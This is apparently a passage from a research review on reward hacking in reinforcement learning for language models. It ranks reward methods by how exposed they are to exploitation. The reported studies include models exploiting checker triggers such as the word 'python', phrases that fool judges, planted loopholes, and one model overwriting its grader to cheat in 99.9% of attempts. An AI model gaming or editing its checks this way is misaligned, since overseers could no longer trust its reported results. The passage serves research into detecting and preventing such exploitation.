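Bootstrapping can still mislead the policy if the critic learns too slowly, can't represent the difference between good and bad text, or learns mainly from its own predictions. Learning mainly from its own predictions contributed to the collapse of ordinary PPO on long reasoning, but that failure was easy to see because the measured accuracy fell too. In reward hacking, the measured reward keeps rising, so developers need a separate test to detect the problem.

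Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that nearly all methods for language models use the actual final reward instead of bootstrapping, so this problem affects only a few of them. But a critic can't correct a faulty outcome reward. If a checker accepts wrong answers that contain a certain word, an accurate critic learns to predict a reward after that word, and the word itself gets the credit. The model could then learn the trick from fewer rollouts than with uniform credit. Resampling would have the same effect.

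### When step rewards cancel

Potential-based shaping also keeps the model from gaining reward through repetition, as long as the model loses reward whenever the score falls. If a method rewards rises and ignores falls, the model earns another 0.3 each time the score drops to 0.5 and returns to 0.8. Marginal Information Gain and the conditional reward model avoid such loops, but a failed solution can still receive too much reward.

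### Guessing answers and fooling the checker

A model can exploit outcome rewards too, because an answer check can't distinguish a derivation from a correct guess. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) examined correct answers that models reached by guessing, numerical search or working backwards from a candidate. In one problem, the model had to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. It took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tested nearby numbers until six primes gave the right product.

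Such shortcuts were much more common on hard problems. They appeared in 2.2% of solutions to common mathematics problems, 28.3% at Olympiad level and 37.4% on HLE, a collection of very difficult questions. Between 8.2% and 44.1% of the answers counted as correct used shortcuts, depending on the model. The automatic detector agreed with human experts in about 75% of cases and missed many of the shortcuts the experts had found, so the true shares may be higher.

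Ren and colleagues tested models that were already trained, so their results don't show that outcome rewards caused the behaviour. Whether the behaviour is a fault depends on the goal. Someone who only needs the six primes has no reason to object to the model finding them by search, but an answer found that way is poor evidence that the model can apply the intended theory.

Training experiments show that the effects of a faulty checker depend on the kind of error. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts a share $\rho^+$ of wrong answers and wrongly rejects a share $\rho^-$ of right ones, at random. The average reward is then $1-\rho^-$ for a right answer and $\rho^+$ for a wrong one, a difference of

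$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

If both shares are 40%, $J$ is 0.2, so the signal is only a fifth as strong but still favours right answers. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct.

Errors that the model can learn to trigger are far more harmful. Gupta and Joshi report that a model reached 85.6% accuracy when trained with a correct checker, but only 0.6% when the checker accepted wrong answers containing the word "python". When a similar trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it. In another study, phrases that typically introduce reasoning could fool the judge model, and 94% of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:".

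Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a loophole planted in the prompts. The training reward reached about 0.9 within 50 steps. The true reward, measured without the loophole, peaked at 0.505, fell to 0.19 after one pass through the data and reached zero after two. Limiting updates to directions learned from a short period of clean training kept the true reward above 0.5. The experiment was preliminary and the loophole deliberate, but it shows that a single reward at the end can damage a model as badly as step rewards can.

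Program tests have natural loopholes. Gupta and Joshi cite an attack that found wrong repairs that passed the tests for 28.5% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it tried. The attack deliberately searched for these weaknesses, which ordinary training may not find. In another study, weak tests inflated the training reward by about eight points but hardly affected accuracy on new problems, and the model did not exploit them more over 800 steps. But one small model that could overwrite the program that graded it ended up cheating in 99.9% of its attempts and solving 1.2% of the problems.

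Dense and outcome rewards can also fail together. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of PURE's process rewards, training was stable until the answer checker began to accept long, repetitive responses as correct. Training then collapsed within five updates. The process reward model could in principle have detected the repetition, but its training data contained no examples like it.

### Ranking the methods by exposure

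The ranking below runs from most to least exposed to exploitation, assuming that all the methods work on the same task and that any answer checks they use are equally reliable.

| Method | What a false score can gain in one rollout |
|---|---|
| 1. Sum of learned step scores | Grows with the number of steps |
| 2. Rubric, judge or lowest step score, without an answer check | Up to the full reward, once |
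| 3. Learned score with a limit and an answer check | A limited bonus, plus any errors in the check |
| 4. Stronger teacher's token scores | Closer imitation of the teacher, including its faults |
| 5. Critic with bootstrapping | No added reward, but temporary errors in credit |
| 6. Uniform credit, resampling or a critic at λ = 1 | Only errors in the answer check |

Exact potential-based shaping belongs with row 5, because it adds nothing to the total reward but can distort individual updates. Among turn-level methods, GiGPO, which relies on outcomes, belongs in row 6, while methods that add a judge's score for every turn are closer to row 1 unless they subtract an average or otherwise limit the total.

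Direct comparisons support the position of summed step scores. Gao and colleagues compared them with clipped scores and with the answer check alone. Cheng and colleagues compared them with the minimum step score, with and without some checked answers. Both teams used small models and mathematics problems. There is also some direct support for the gap between rows 2 and 3, since PURE remained stable with a few checked answers but not without them.

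The rest of the order is inferred. The rubric experiments used medical and scientific questions that had no exact check, so they can't show whether rubrics are safer than PRMs. Withholding rubric points when an essential criterion fails should reduce the risk of exploitation. So should Posterior-GRPO, which *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes as giving process rewards for code only if the program passes its tests. The places of teachers and critics are based on how those methods calculate credit, not on experiments that gave every method the same loophole.

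The order could change with the quality of the check. For example, a rubric with a careful judge may be safer than a test suite that the model can edit. The quality of the check matters most for agents, which can often change files and other parts of their environment. Gupta and Joshi found audits of the checkers used for agents, but no studies of how errors in those checkers affect training.
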